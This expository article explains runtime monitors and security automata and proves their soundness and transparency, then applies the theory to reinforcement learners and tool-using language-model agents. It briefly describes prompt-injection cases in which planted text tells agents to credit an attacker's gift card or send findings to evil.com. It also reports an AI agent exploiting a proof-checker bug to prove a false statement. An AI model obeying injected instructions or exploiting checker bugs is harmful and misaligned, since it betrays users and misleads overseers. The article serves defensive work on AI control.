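# Shielded execution and safety automata: when a runtime monitor can guarantee that no policy violation occurs

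## What a runtime monitor promises

Runtime enforcement is a technique from computer security. A component called a monitor checks every action a program proposes against a written policy before the action takes effect, then allows, refuses or changes the action. Operating systems, firewalls and Java virtual machines all contain such monitors, and in the past decade or so researchers have built them for machine-learning systems too. The technique can come with a mathematical proof that, under stated conditions, the actions that get through never break the policy, whatever the program proposes.

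### One program and one rule

Suppose someone downloads a program they have no reason to trust. The program can read files on the computer and send messages over the network. The owner accepts either action alone, but a program that reads a private file and then sends a message may be passing the file's contents to a stranger. The owner therefore sets a rule that the program may not send messages once it has read a file. Schneider used this rule as his first worked example in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), with Java programs that arrive over a network in mind.

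A monitor for the rule needs one bit of memory. It sits between the program and the operating system and intercepts every request to read or send. The bit starts at 0, and while it is 0 the monitor allows both. The first read sets it to 1, and from then on the monitor allows reads but blocks sends. If the program asks to send, read, read and send, in that order, the monitor allows the first three requests and blocks the last before it reaches the network. A fixed list of permissions could not express this rule, because whether the program may send depends on whether it has already read.

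Monitors differ in what happens after they block a forbidden send. Schneider's terminates the program. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) also describes a system that asks for permission before each action and, if denied, continues with a different action.

### Traces, policies and bad prefixes

The program in the example is the *target*, the system whose actions the monitor checks. A *trace* is the sequence of actions that a system carries out. It may be finite or infinite, since some systems, such as web servers and machine controllers, have no set end point. The theory applies equally to memory accesses, file operations and emails, as long as the policy is defined over the same actions that the monitor receives.

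Let Σ be the set of actions and Σ^∞ the set of all finite and infinite sequences of actions, called traces. A *policy* P is the subset of Σ^∞ containing the allowed traces. Schneider's definition is broader and includes policies that compare several possible executions. But a monitor observes only one execution at a time, so it is natural to start with policies that judge each trace on its own.

A *prefix* of a trace is its beginning, up to some point. A *bad prefix* is a finite prefix after which the policy is violated whatever follows. "Read, send" is a bad prefix for the example policy, because no later action can undo the send. "Send, read, read" is not, because the program can still comply with the policy.

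A *safety property* is a policy whose every violation shows in a bad prefix. In symbols, with σᵢ for the first i actions of a trace σ, the policy P is a safety property if

for every σ ∉ P there is an i such that σᵢτ ∉ P for every continuation τ.

A safety property is usually described as a requirement that nothing bad ever happens, a description that goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. "Safety" is a technical term here and need not involve harm. For example, a rule that a program must open its files in alphabetical order is a safety property, while a rule that a patient must eventually receive a medicine is not.

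That second rule is a *liveness property*, meaning that every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies the policy. "Every request is eventually answered" is another. If a request has gone unanswered for a million steps, the answer may still come at the next step, so the trace is not a bad prefix, and neither is any other finite trace. A monitor that can only refuse actions cannot enforce such a policy, because there is never a point at which refusing would help.

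A policy that a monitor can enforce may closely resemble one that it cannot. Schneider gives the example of a seller who, once a customer has paid, may do nothing except serve that customer. A monitor can enforce this safety property, but a seller who takes the money and then does nothing complies with it. The stronger requirement that a paying customer is eventually served has no bad prefixes. Adding a deadline counted in steps creates them. For example, "every request is answered within ten steps" is irreparably violated once ten steps have passed without an answer.

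### The guarantee

Write M(σ) for the trace that gets through the monitor when the target proposes the sequence σ. The guarantee is then a single line:

for every σ ∈ Σ^∞, M(σ) ∈ P.

For every target, every trace that the monitor outputs is in the policy. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) state the requirement for both finite and infinite sequences, so it also covers targets that never stop. In the example, σ is "send, read, read, send" and M(σ) is "send, read, read", which is in P.

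The guarantee is valuable mainly because it holds for every sequence of proposals. Whatever the target does, it produces one of these sequences, so the theorem applies regardless of the target's code, training or purpose. It covers a buggy program, a malicious one and a learner that has barely started to learn. A compiler or a theorem prover can also show that a program keeps to a policy, but it has to analyse that program, and the result holds only for that program. The proof for a monitor, in the next section, uses only the monitor and the policy.

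The guarantee holds even if the target learns from refusals and keeps probing for a gap. Its proposals then depend on the monitor's earlier answers, but the resulting sequence is still one of the sequences σ. By contrast, Ray (2026) points out in *What Can Be Enforced?* that statistical measurements taken on an agent without a monitor need not carry over to the same agent with one, since blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next.

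Even with the theorem, somebody still has to trust the monitor, the route by which actions reach it, and the policy. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents and states explicitly that its guarantee covers what gets executed, not the model's reasoning, and that it holds if the monitor's information about the outside world is correct and every consequential action passes through the monitor. The model can still write a plan to leak a customer's data, but the monitor prevents the forbidden action from running.

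### Soundness and transparency

*Soundness* is the name for the property just stated: every trace that gets through satisfies the policy. Taken alone it is cheap. A monitor that refuses everything lets through only the empty trace, and a program that has done nothing has broken no reasonable rule. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, note that a monitor of this kind can enforce any property at all, though often not usefully. (There is one exception, which their 2005 paper covers. If a policy forbids even the empty trace, along with everything else, then no output is acceptable and no monitor can be sound. They therefore require the empty trace to be allowed.)

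The missing requirement is *transparency*, which means that the monitor leaves every trace that already satisfies the policy unchanged, so M(σ) = σ for every σ ∈ P. A monitor that allows everything is transparent but unsound. The table compares four monitors for the rule about reading and sending. Each one blocks individual actions and lets the program continue.

| Monitor | What gets through of "send, read" | What gets through of "read, send" | Sound? | Transparent? |
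|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows everything | send, read | read, send | no | yes |
| Refuses everything | nothing | nothing | yes | no |
| Refuses every send | read | read | yes | no |
| Refuses sends after a read | send, read | read | yes | yes |

Monitors like the one that refuses every send tend to turn up in practice. They enforce a stricter policy than the owner asked for, which never endangers soundness because, as Schneider observes, ruling out additional traces cannot break a safety property. Without a transparency requirement, a cautious designer could therefore keep tightening the policy until it allows nothing, and the soundness guarantee would still hold.

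Suppose a monitor can only let actions pass or stop the target, and let G be the set of traces that can get through. Soundness means G ⊆ P and transparency means P ⊆ G, so a monitor with both has G = P. Basin and colleagues state the requirements as these two inclusions, restricted to traces that can occur.

The 2003 paper by Ligatti and colleagues distinguishes a strict and a loose reading of "unchanged". Precise enforcement, the strict reading, requires the monitor to pass on each action of a valid trace before it considers the next. Effective enforcement only requires the output to mean the same as the input, so closing a file twice may count as the same as closing it once. Precise enforcement suits interactive programs, where an action returns a value that the program needs before it can go on. Most agents work this way. For example, an agent that looks up an order has to see it before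 deciding what to do with it.

Even a sound and transparent monitor can block harmless actions, because both requirements are relative to P. If P forbids all sending, a monitor that blocks every message is transparent, but it makes a mail program useless. The opening rule has a milder version of this fault. It stops a harmless message after a harmless read because it ignores which file the program read and what the message contains.

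### Learners and agents as targets

A reinforcement learner is a program that learns by trial and error which actions lead to more reward. Its surroundings are usually modelled as a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a numerical reward for each transition. At every step the learner observes the state and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. The learner looks for a *strategy*, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. (Reinforcement learning researchers call this rule a "policy", but here that word means the requirement a monitor enforces.) *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a hot-water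 tank. The learner opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level. The policy requires that the tank never overflow or run dry and that each valve setting last at least three seconds.

A monitor is attractive in this setting because the learner works by trial and error, and may learn that overflowing is bad by letting the tank overflow. The one-bit monitor is not enough for this example. Whether the valve may open depends on the water level, so the trace has to record observed states as well as actions. And if the valve must stay open for three seconds once opened, the monitor can't wait until the tank is full to intervene. A monitor for a learner, called a *shield*, therefore uses a model of the environment to refuse actions that could lead to a violation later.

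*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a tool-using agent as a language model with a list of tools that it can invoke by generating *tool calls*. A tool call is a piece of text that names a function and its arguments. Ordinary software around the model extracts the call from the text, runs the function, and adds the result to the model's input, after which the model generates its next piece of text. The functions can read a customer's order, issue a refund or send an email. The trace is the sequence of tool calls, and Kamath and colleagues also include the results of the calls and the state of the tools. The natural place for the monitor is between the model's text and the function. One of their policies, for a shop's customer-service agent, requires the agent to establish who the customer is before it opens an order. This is again a safety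 property about which of two actions comes first, and a trace in which the agent opens the order before it identifies the customer is a bad prefix.

Such a target is untrusted because text that arrives through a tool can change what the model does next. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, an attacker plants an instruction in a tool's output, and a shop's agent that reads it tries to put a price difference on the attacker's gift card. The monitor denies the call because the customer has not confirmed it and the card does not belong to the account, so it does not have to detect the manipulation.

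### From reference monitors to agents

The idea of a runtime monitor is older than its theory. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported to the US Air Force on how users with different clearances could share one computer when some of them might be malicious. The report's central proposal was the *reference monitor*, which checks every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that every reference pass through it, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely. The operating system of one Honeywell computer of the time was too large to meet the last requirement, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including its supporting software.

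Schneider showed in 2000 that monitors that watch a target and stop it can enforce only safety properties, and he introduced *security automata*, the state machines that specify such policies. Ligatti and colleagues then studied monitors that can also suppress actions and insert their own. Shields came from a different field, the automatic construction of controllers from logical specifications. Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed them in 2015, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted them to reinforcement learning in 2017.

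*AgentSpec* (2025) describes its framework as the first known to systematically enforce customizable safety rules on language-model agents at runtime. A rule might require the user to confirm any payment above some threshold. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses Anderson's reference monitor as the framework for monitoring agents that write and run code. As an example of what its policies can provably ensure, it gives a ban on network access after an agent has read a sensitive file, which is close to Schneider's original example.

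## The security automaton and the proof of soundness

The one-bit monitor for reading and sending is a simple example of what Schneider named a *security automaton*, a state machine that reads a trace one action at a time and has no transition for an action that would violate the policy. Its state records what the monitor must remember about the past, and the proof of soundness uses little else.

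### States and transitions

A security automaton consists of

- a countable set Q of states,
- a set Q₀ ⊆ Q of initial states,
- a countable set I of input symbols, which here are the actions in Σ,
- a transition function δ : Q × I → 2^Q, which maps a state and an action to the set of states that the automaton may move to.

While it reads a trace, the automaton keeps a set Q′ of current states, initially equal to Q₀. When it reads an action a, it replaces Q′ with the union of the sets δ(q, a) for all q in Q′. It rejects the trace if Q′ ever becomes empty and accepts it otherwise. This rule works for infinite traces as well as finite ones. An ordinary finite automaton handles only finite traces, because it accepts or rejects according to its state when the input ends.

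The automata in the examples below have one current state at a time. If an automaton can have several at once, a designer can treat each set Q′ that can arise as a single state of a new automaton. So from here on, there is one initial state q₀, and δ(q, a) is either one state or undefined.

The automaton for "no send after a file read" has two states, N for "no file read yet" and F for "file read". It starts in N.

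| Current state | On "read" | On "send" | On any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | move to F | stay in N | stay in N |
| F | stay in F | no transition | stay in F |

The prohibition is the single cell without a transition.

Tables become unwieldy for larger policies, so Schneider also describes states by variables and transitions by *guarded commands*, each pairing a condition on the action and the variables with an update to the variables. In his example, a system of access rights, the state consists of a set of users, a set of objects and a set recording who has which right to what. A user can operate on an object only if the matching right is recorded, and a user who controls an object can grant and withdraw other users' rights to it. Seven guarded commands specify all of this, including how users and objects are created and deleted, whereas a table would have to list every possible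 combination of rights.

### The enforcement loop

To enforce the policy, the monitor runs the automaton alongside the target. Each time the target is about to act, four things happen:

1. The monitor intercepts the proposed action a.
2. It looks up δ(q, a), where q is the current state.
3. If there is a transition, the monitor moves to the new state and lets the action run.
4. If there is no transition, the monitor blocks the action and stays in state q. It then either terminates the target, as in Schneider's design, or reports the refusal and waits for the next proposal.

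Suppose the target proposes send, read, send, read, print, send. The table follows both kinds of monitor.

| Proposed action | State before | Verdict | State after | Trace so far if the monitor refuses and carries on | Trace so far if the monitor terminates the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| send | N | allow | N | send | send |
| read | N | allow | F | send, read | send, read |
| send | F | block | F | send, read | send, read (target stopped) |
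| read | F | allow | F | send, read, read | send, read |
| print | F | allow | F | send, read, read, print | send, read |
| send | F | block | F | send, read, read, print | send, read |

The terminating monitor stops the program before it makes the last three proposals. Both final traces comply with the policy, but the refusing monitor lets the program finish the harmless part of its work.

Instead of terminating the target over one bad request, a monitor could notify it so that it can try another action. Schneider considers this less drastic option but keeps termination for generality. Some safety properties contain traces that no action can extend without a violation, and at the end of such a trace a notified target has no acceptable action left to try. He argues that allowing monitors to notify would not enlarge the set of enforceable policies, and that requiring them to do so would shrink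 it. Ligatti and colleagues reach a matching result in their 2003 paper for *truncation automata*, which can only terminate the target, and *suppression automata*, which can also drop single actions. Both precisely enforce exactly the safety properties if the target can propose any sequence of actions.

The choice matters more when something is already known about the target. In an example from the same paper, every program acquires a resource, uses it at most twice and releases it. The owner then tightens the limit to one use. A monitor that drops the second use still lets the release through. One that terminates the program at the second use leaves the resource locked and can't insert the missing release. Similarly, an agent in the middle of a long task may have a half-finished booking or an open transaction when the monitor intervenes.

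A monitor that blocks an action must leave its state unchanged, because the state records what has happened and the blocked action has not happened. Sistla and colleagues prove this as a separate theorem for Tether, their monitor for coding agents, showing that a denied action does not change the security labels on files, the agent's privileges, or the record of what sensitive data the agent has seen.

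### Proof of soundness and transparency

Let P be the set of traces that the automaton accepts. P is a safety property because the automaton rejects a trace after finitely many actions, and no continuation can give it a current state again. Conversely, Ligatti and colleagues construct an automaton for any safety property P by using the finite traces in P as states. After the trace t, the automaton is in state t and has a transition for action a exactly when the trace ta is also in P. They assume that P contains the empty trace and that a program can decide whether a finite trace is in P. The two-state automaton above compresses this one by merging all the traces that contain a read into F and all the others into N.

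Now let σ = a₁a₂a₃… be any sequence of proposals. Write tₖ for the trace that has got through after k proposals, and qₖ for the monitor's state at that point. The proof shows that the following statement, the *invariant*, holds for every k:

reading tₖ from the start takes the automaton to state qₖ.

Whenever this is true, the automaton has read all of tₖ without getting stuck, so tₖ is in P.

Before the first proposal, t₀ is the empty trace and the monitor is in q₀, so the invariant holds for k = 0. Suppose it holds for some k and the target proposes aₖ₊₁. There are two cases.

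If δ(qₖ, aₖ₊₁) is undefined, the monitor blocks the action. Then tₖ₊₁ = tₖ and qₖ₊₁ = qₖ, so the invariant still holds.

If δ(qₖ, aₖ₊₁) is defined, the monitor lets aₖ₊₁ run. Then tₖ₊₁ is tₖ followed by aₖ₊₁, and qₖ₊₁ = δ(qₖ, aₖ₊₁). By assumption, reading tₖ takes the automaton to qₖ. Reading aₖ₊₁ then takes it to qₖ₊₁, so the invariant still holds.

By induction, the claim holds for every k, so M(σ) ∈ P for every finite σ. The argument also covers a monitor that terminates the target, because the trace stops growing at the first blocked action.

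The proof needs one more step when σ is infinite. If the monitor allows only finitely many actions, then M(σ) equals tₖ for some k, which the induction already covers. Otherwise M(σ) is infinite. Suppose it were not in P. Since P is a safety property, the first i actions of M(σ), for some i, would form a bad prefix, which is itself outside P. But these i actions are the trace tₖ when the monitor allowed its i-th action, and every tₖ is in P. This is a contradiction, so M(σ) ∈ P.

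This step of the proof requires P to be a safety property. It would fail for the policy that a program may send only finitely many messages. Every finite trace complies with that policy, so a monitor that checks each finite trace as it grows would never intervene, and a program could send messages forever. The limit of the traces tₖ would then violate the policy even though every tₖ satisfies it.

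To prove transparency, let σ be a sequence in P, and suppose the monitor blocks some action in it. Let aₖ₊₁ be the first blocked action. Everything before it got through, so tₖ = a₁…aₖ, and by the invariant the automaton is in state qₖ after reading these k actions. The monitor blocked aₖ₊₁ because δ(qₖ, aₖ₊₁) is undefined. The automaton would then get stuck on reading a₁…aₖ₊₁, a prefix of σ, and would reject σ, which contradicts σ being in P. So the monitor blocks nothing, and M(σ) = σ whether σ is finite or infinite.

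Neither proof depends on where aₖ₊₁ came from. Each step concerns one state and one proposal, and induction extends the result to runs of any length. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) contrasts this kind of proof with testing. (Π₁ is the logicians' label for a claim that every case passes some check, and Σ₁ for a claim that at least one does.) A passed test covers one input for a limited number of steps, and no finite list of passed tests covers all inputs. An invariant covers them all because it holds at the start, every step preserves it, and it rules out a violation. Such an invariant may be very hard to find for an arbitrary program, or may not exist, but it is easy to find for a monitor because the designer chose the monitor's state for this purpose.

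### The same induction in a proof checker

The proof is short enough to check by hand, but researchers have also checked it in Lean 4, a programming language and proof checker whose small core program, the kernel, verifies each step. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) applies the proof to language-model agents that probe websites for security holes on behalf of a client. Such an agent must be able to attack the systems its client has authorized, but no others. The paper's example is an engagement letter that permits only GET and HEAD requests to the subdomains of example.com, up to a total of 10,000, and allows reports only to the operator's dashboard.

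They turn a letter like this into a formal *contract* and call an action admissible if it passes five checks, given the trace so far. The target must be in scope, the type of action must be on the allowed list, it must not be on the forbidden list, total usage must stay within budget, and any declared disclosure must go to an approved recipient. In their sample run, an in-scope page redirects the agent to admin.example-corp.com. The monitor allows the original request but blocks the follow-up, because the new address is out of scope. Another page contains hidden instructions to send all findings to evil.com, and the monitor blocks that request for the same reason. The budget check depends on earlier actions. After 9,999 requests the agent may make only one more, so the monitor has to keep a running count.

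Their Theorem 6.5 states that for every finite sequence of proposals, the trace of allowed actions satisfies the contract. The proof is the induction given above, with the trace so far as the state. A denial appends nothing, and an allowed action has already passed the check that compliance requires. By Corollary 6.6, the agent's real effects therefore satisfy the contract whatever the model's internal strategy, even if an attacker controls the model.

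Lean checked the theorem but not the corollary. The corollary also assumes that the deployed monitor behaves like the function in the theorem and that every relevant effect passes through it. Whether this holds depends on the installation and cannot be derived from definitions. The formal core also covers only finite traces, and David and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim a theorem about infinite ones. This limit matters little in practice, since the finite theorem already rules out every bad prefix.

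Other recent work makes a similar division between what it proves and what it leaves unproved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes a Lean model of permissions for agents with 139 theorems, 20 of which are counterexamples showing where a check or an assumption fails. The model proves safety over events by induction, but it assumes that the service issuing approvals is honest and does not show that the service records them correctly. In Tether, the Lean definition of the policy language is also the program that makes the decisions, so the rules in the proof are the rules that run. However, Tether must infer from low-level system calls that a command copied or uploaded a file, and Sistla and colleagues have no proof that this translation is correct. They test it by generating random chains of file operations with known effects, running them through various shell commands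 and kernel functions, and comparing the verdicts.

The proof checker can also be wrong. Kang and Kim report that Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug in the kernel in version 4.32.1 and three more in version 4.34.0. An OpenAI agent had used one of these bugs to prove a false statement in two separate ways. The risk is slight for a theorem as simple as this one, because a reader can follow every step without the software. The risk matters more for long proofs about particular policies, because few people will read them.

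### Several policies at once

An owner usually has more than one rule. Schneider recommends writing each as its own small automaton, because a single large policy is hard to understand, and then enforcing their conjunction. Monitors that terminate the target can do this by running in series. The first outputs a trace in P₁, and the second truncates that trace if necessary to keep it in P₂. The result is still in P₁, because P₁ is a safety property and so contains every prefix of its traces. The result is therefore in P₁ ∩ P₂. A trace already in both policies passes through both monitors unchanged.

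Combining monitors that refuse single actions takes more care, because monitors that are each sound on their own can together allow a violation. Take again the shop whose agent must identify a customer before opening an order. One monitor enforces this rule, and a second enforces a privacy rule that forbids identifying customers by telephone number. When the agent proposes to identify someone by telephone number, the first monitor allows it and moves to the state "customer identified", but the second then blocks it. The agent next proposes to open the order. The first monitor allows this because it is still in that state, and the second has no rule against it. The agent has now opened an order for a customer it never identified.

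The remedy is to check each proposal against all the monitors first and update their states only if all of them allow it. Two monitors then behave like a single automaton whose state is a pair (q₁, q₂) and which has a transition only where both monitors do. Schneider describes such a conjunction automaton, which rejects a trace exactly when at least one of its components does. Because it is an ordinary security automaton, the proofs of soundness and transparency apply to it unchanged.

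In Tether, a policy can list other policies as required, and the shared state changes only if the combined verdict is to allow. Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that no local rule, default or special permission can override a denial by a required policy, and that the order of the rules makes no difference. The policy in their experiments combines four required policies, which protect secrets, guard system files, prevent data from leaving the machine and limit administrator privileges.

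David and colleagues combine two contracts by intersecting their scopes and their allowed actions, taking the union of their forbidden actions, and using the smaller of each pair of budgets. They prove in Lean that a trace satisfying the combined contract satisfies both originals, provided the two contracts count costs and identify disclosures in the same way. They do not claim the converse, that a trace satisfying both originals also satisfies the combined contract. The theorem therefore extends soundness to the combined contract but does not rule out that its monitor blocks a trace both originals would allow.

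Separate automata also let each computer in a distributed system enforce the rules that concern its own actions. This reduces communication, and enforcing one machine's rules doesn't require trusting the others.

### Building the monitor into a program

An implementation has to notice that the target is about to act, then look up and carry out the transition. Schneider points out that the overhead depends mainly on how often this happens. If the policy refers to arbitrary details of the program's memory, the monitor has to intervene at every machine instruction, which can add a great deal of overhead. If it refers only to files, the monitor can run when the program calls the operating system, which takes control at that point anyway. Designers can also have the monitor ignore any action that would leave the automaton in the same state. Memory protection hardware does this in effect, by interrupting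 the program only when it reaches outside its permitted region.

The time each check takes depends on how compactly the state summarizes the past. For the contracts of David and colleagues, a monitor that recomputes the total over the whole trace at every request slows down as the trace grows. If the monitor stores a running total instead, the time for the core check does not depend on the length of the trace. David and colleagues note that a real system also spends time interpreting each request before checking it.

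Running a monitor as a separate process adds time for switching between processes, and the monitor detects only events that trigger a switch, such as operating system calls. *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 1999) avoids both problems by writing the automaton into the program itself, which produces an *inlined* reference monitor. Its two prototypes, one for Intel x86 machine code and one for Java bytecode, rewrite a program before it runs.

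The tool rewrites a program in four phases. It places a copy of the automaton before every instruction, evaluates each transition condition as far as that instruction permits, deletes the transitions whose conditions are false, and compiles the rest into code. For the rule about reading and sending, the tool adds no code before an instruction that does neither. Before a file read, the Java version inserts two instructions that set a state variable to 1. Before a send, it inserts three instructions that load the variable, skip ahead if it is 0, and otherwise halt the program.

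The inserted code runs inside an untrusted program, which must be unable to overwrite the variable or jump past the check. Java's type checks mostly prevent this, but the policy must also forbid a few indirect routes, such as loading new classes at run time. Erlingsson and Schneider's x86 tool protects itself by always adding a policy that confines the program's writes and jumps to permitted locations.

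On three programs, they compared the x86 prototype with MiSFIT, a tool made specifically for memory protection. The figures are running times, given as multiples of the unmodified program's.

| Program | MiSFIT | SASI |
|---|---|---|
| Page-eviction list (memory-intensive) | 2.38 | 3.64 |
| Log-structured disk | 1.58 | 1.65 |
| MD5 message digest | 1.33 | 1.36 |

The memory-intensive program slows down most because it triggers a check at each indirect memory access. These measurements come from a 266 MHz Pentium II enforcing a policy about individual memory accesses, so they are a poor guide to the overhead of checking an agent's tool calls, which are far less frequent. Erlingsson and Schneider also reproduced the checks of Java's built-in security manager from a specification about four pages long and found no statistically significant difference in overhead.

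Analysing the program as a whole could have removed more of the redundant checks, but this was left out to keep the rewriting tool small, because the tool is part of what the user has to trust. The x86 version came to about 5,000 lines of code.

They concluded that neither prototype could become a practical tool. The policy language could only record the past as one of a list of states, which made it awkward to express rules such as requiring two operations to use the same file name. x86 code also doesn't represent function calls explicitly, so policy writers had to reconstruct them from patterns of instructions. They found Java more promising because its bytecode keeps the names of classes and methods. Tool calls are easier still in this respect, since each one arrives with a function name and arguments.

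Schneider names three assumptions behind any monitor of this kind. The automaton's state must fit in finite memory. The monitor must be able to stop the target from producing further actions. Finally, the monitor must receive a correct and complete account of the target's actions, and the target must be unable to interfere with the automaton's transitions.

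## Which policies a monitor can enforce

The soundness proof for security automata assumed that the policy is a safety property. Schneider showed that a monitor that can only watch a target and stop it can enforce only safety properties. A monitor that can also hold actions back and release them later can enforce more policies, provided the actions can be delayed.

### Schneider's three conditions

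Schneider defines a policy as any condition on the whole set S of traces that a target can produce. He then considers a monitor that observes one run as it unfolds, has no information about the future and can intervene only by stopping the target. A policy that this monitor can enforce must meet three conditions.

1. There is a set P of allowed traces, and a target complies exactly when every trace in S belongs to P. The monitor observes only the present run, so its verdict cannot depend on what the target might have done instead.
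2. If a finite trace t is outside P, so is every continuation of t. The target might stop right after t, so the monitor has to prevent t even if some continuation would repair the violation. Preventing t also prevents every trace that begins with t.
3. If a trace σ is outside P, so is some finite prefix σᵢ. A monitor that stops a run does so after finitely many steps, on the basis of those steps alone.

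Together these conditions make P a safety property. If σ is outside P, then by condition 3 some prefix σᵢ is outside P, and by condition 2 σᵢτ is outside P for every continuation τ. So σᵢ is a bad prefix of σ.

None of the conditions is redundant. The policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails only condition 2, since the trace "pay" violates the policy but its extension "pay, confirm" does not. The policy "the program sends only finitely many messages" fails only condition 3, because every finite trace complies with the policy.

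### Access control, information flow and availability

Schneider tests the conditions on three standard kinds of security policy. Access control satisfies them, and its bad prefixes are the traces that end in a forbidden operation.

Information flow policies restrict what an observer can infer about secret data, and they fail condition 1. Suppose a program reads a secret bit x and prints a bit y, and write each trace as the pair (x, y). If the program chooses y by a coin toss, it can produce all four traces (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and its output reveals nothing about x. A program that can produce only (0,0) and (1,1) prints the secret itself. If a set P of allowed traces expressed the policy, P would have to contain all four traces, because the first program complies. But then the second program would also comply, because P would contain both of its traces. So no such set exists, and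 a monitor that observes the trace (1,1) cannot determine which of the two programs produced it.

Monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter policy that can be defined as a set of allowed traces. The rule against sending messages after a file read is one such policy, so it also blocks some harmless messages.

Availability means that nobody is denied a resource forever. Like the rule that every request is eventually answered, it has no bad prefixes, so a monitor cannot enforce it. Setting a maximum waiting time turns it into a safety property, but if the limit is in seconds, a monitor cannot stop the clock to prevent a violation.

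### What the monitor has to compute

A policy can be a safety property and still be unenforceable, because the monitor must work out whether the next action is allowed before that action runs. For example, a policy might let an agent start a script only if the script will eventually finish. This is a safety property, since no later action can undo the start of a script that never finishes. But Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every script whether it finishes, so no monitor for this policy can be both sound and transparent. An owner would need a stricter rule, such as one that allows only scripts without loops.

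Some monitors can only let actions pass or terminate the target. Ligatti and colleagues prove that such a monitor can soundly and transparently enforce a policy P if and only if P is a safety property, P contains the empty trace, and an algorithm can decide whether any given finite trace is in P. They credit Mahesh Viswanathan, Moonjoo Kim and others with adding the computability requirement to Schneider's conditions.

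Even with this requirement, monitors can enforce some policies that no analysis done before the program runs can enforce. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of a program that must never write to the first 512 cells of its memory, which stand for the boot sector of a disk. A monitor can enforce this rule by comparing the address of each write with 512. An analyser that has to accept or reject every program before it runs cannot enforce exactly this rule, because it could then also solve the halting problem. If a write to cell 0 is added at the end of any program that leaves the boot sector alone, the new program breaks the rule exactly when the original finishes.

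Hamlen and colleagues also showed that the class of policies described by Schneider and Viswanathan is only an upper bound on what execution monitors can enforce. Researchers had thought the class was exact, but it contains policies that no monitor can enforce. Hamlen and colleagues get the exact class by intersecting this one with the policies that a tool can enforce by rewriting programs before they run. They also distinguish two reasons why a monitor may fail. It may not observe the events that matter, and then no other monitor that observes the same events would do better. It may also lack the computing power to act on what it does observe, in which case a different mechanism might succeed.

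Finite memory also limits which policies a monitor can enforce, because a security automaton may have infinitely many states and a computer has only finitely many. Schneider gives the example of a safety property that requires a variable to equal the sum of all its earlier values at every step. Enforcing it takes unlimited memory because the monitor has to store a sum that can grow without bound.

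Finite memory is not enough to enforce some policies. Suppose a program may never release a resource more times than it has acquired it, and the monitor has n states. Among the traces with 0, 1, …, n acquisitions, at least two must leave the monitor in the same state, say those with i and j acquisitions, where i < j. Transparency requires the monitor to allow j releases after j acquisitions, so it also allows j releases after i acquisitions, which violates the policy.

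This limit hardly matters in practice, since a 64-bit counter would take centuries to overflow at a billion acquisitions a second. Schneider expects real policies to need only modest storage and does not regard the limit as a practical one. Many rules need little memory even in theory. For example, a monitor enforcing a budget of 10,000 requests never has to count past 10,000.

### Holding actions back

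Schneider's conditions apply to a monitor that must let an action through or stop it. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002), in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, introduced the *edit automaton*, which can also suppress an action without ending the run and insert actions of its own. In the version that Ligatti and colleagues published in 2005, the automaton reads the target's next proposed action and makes one of two moves:

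- it outputs some action and leaves the proposal waiting, or
- it removes the proposal and outputs nothing.

These two moves are enough to build the others. To allow an action, the automaton outputs it and then removes the proposal. To stop the target, it removes every proposal from then on. To hold an action back, it removes the proposal, records it in its state and outputs it later. Meanwhile, the target continues as if the action had happened. Databases do the same when they write a transaction's changes to a separate list and apply them only once the transaction is complete.

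Suppose a policy requires that every payment eventually be followed by a confirmation, and a shopping program proposes browse, pay, browse, confirm, pay, browse and then stops. The monitor releases the actions it is holding whenever the whole sequence proposed so far complies with the policy.

| Proposed action | Do the proposals so far comply? | Released now | Still held |
|---|---|---|---|
| browse | yes | browse | nothing |
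| pay | no | nothing | pay |
| browse | no | nothing | pay, browse |
| confirm | yes | pay, browse, confirm | nothing |
| pay | no | nothing | pay |
| browse | no | nothing | pay, browse |

The monitor lets through "browse, pay, browse, confirm". It withholds the second payment because its confirmation never came. It also withholds the last "browse", although that action is harmless, because releasing it before the payment would change the order of the actions and violate transparency if a confirmation then arrived.

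### Renewal properties

Ligatti and colleagues call the policies for which this method works *infinite renewal properties*. A policy P is a renewal property if, for every infinite trace σ,

σ ∈ P exactly when infinitely many finite prefixes of σ are in P.

The payment policy qualifies. If an infinite trace contains a payment that nobody ever confirms, no prefix that includes that payment complies, so only finitely many prefixes do. If every payment is eventually confirmed, infinitely many prefixes comply. When the payments stop at some point, every prefix complies once all of them have been confirmed. When the payments go on forever, so do the confirmations, and each confirmation completes another compliant prefix.

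Their theorem states that every renewal property has an edit automaton that enforces it soundly and transparently, provided that the property contains the empty trace and an algorithm can decide whether a finite trace complies. The automaton in the table does this. At each point, its output so far is the longest compliant prefix of the proposals, and the proof works through the consequences for each kind of σ.

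- If σ is finite, M(σ) is its longest compliant prefix. There always is one, because the empty trace complies. If σ itself complies, then M(σ) = σ.
- If σ is infinite and in P, compliant prefixes keep turning up, so the monitor eventually releases every action and M(σ) = σ.
- If σ is infinite and not in P, it has only finitely many compliant prefixes. The monitor releases the longest of them and holds everything after it forever, so M(σ) is in P.

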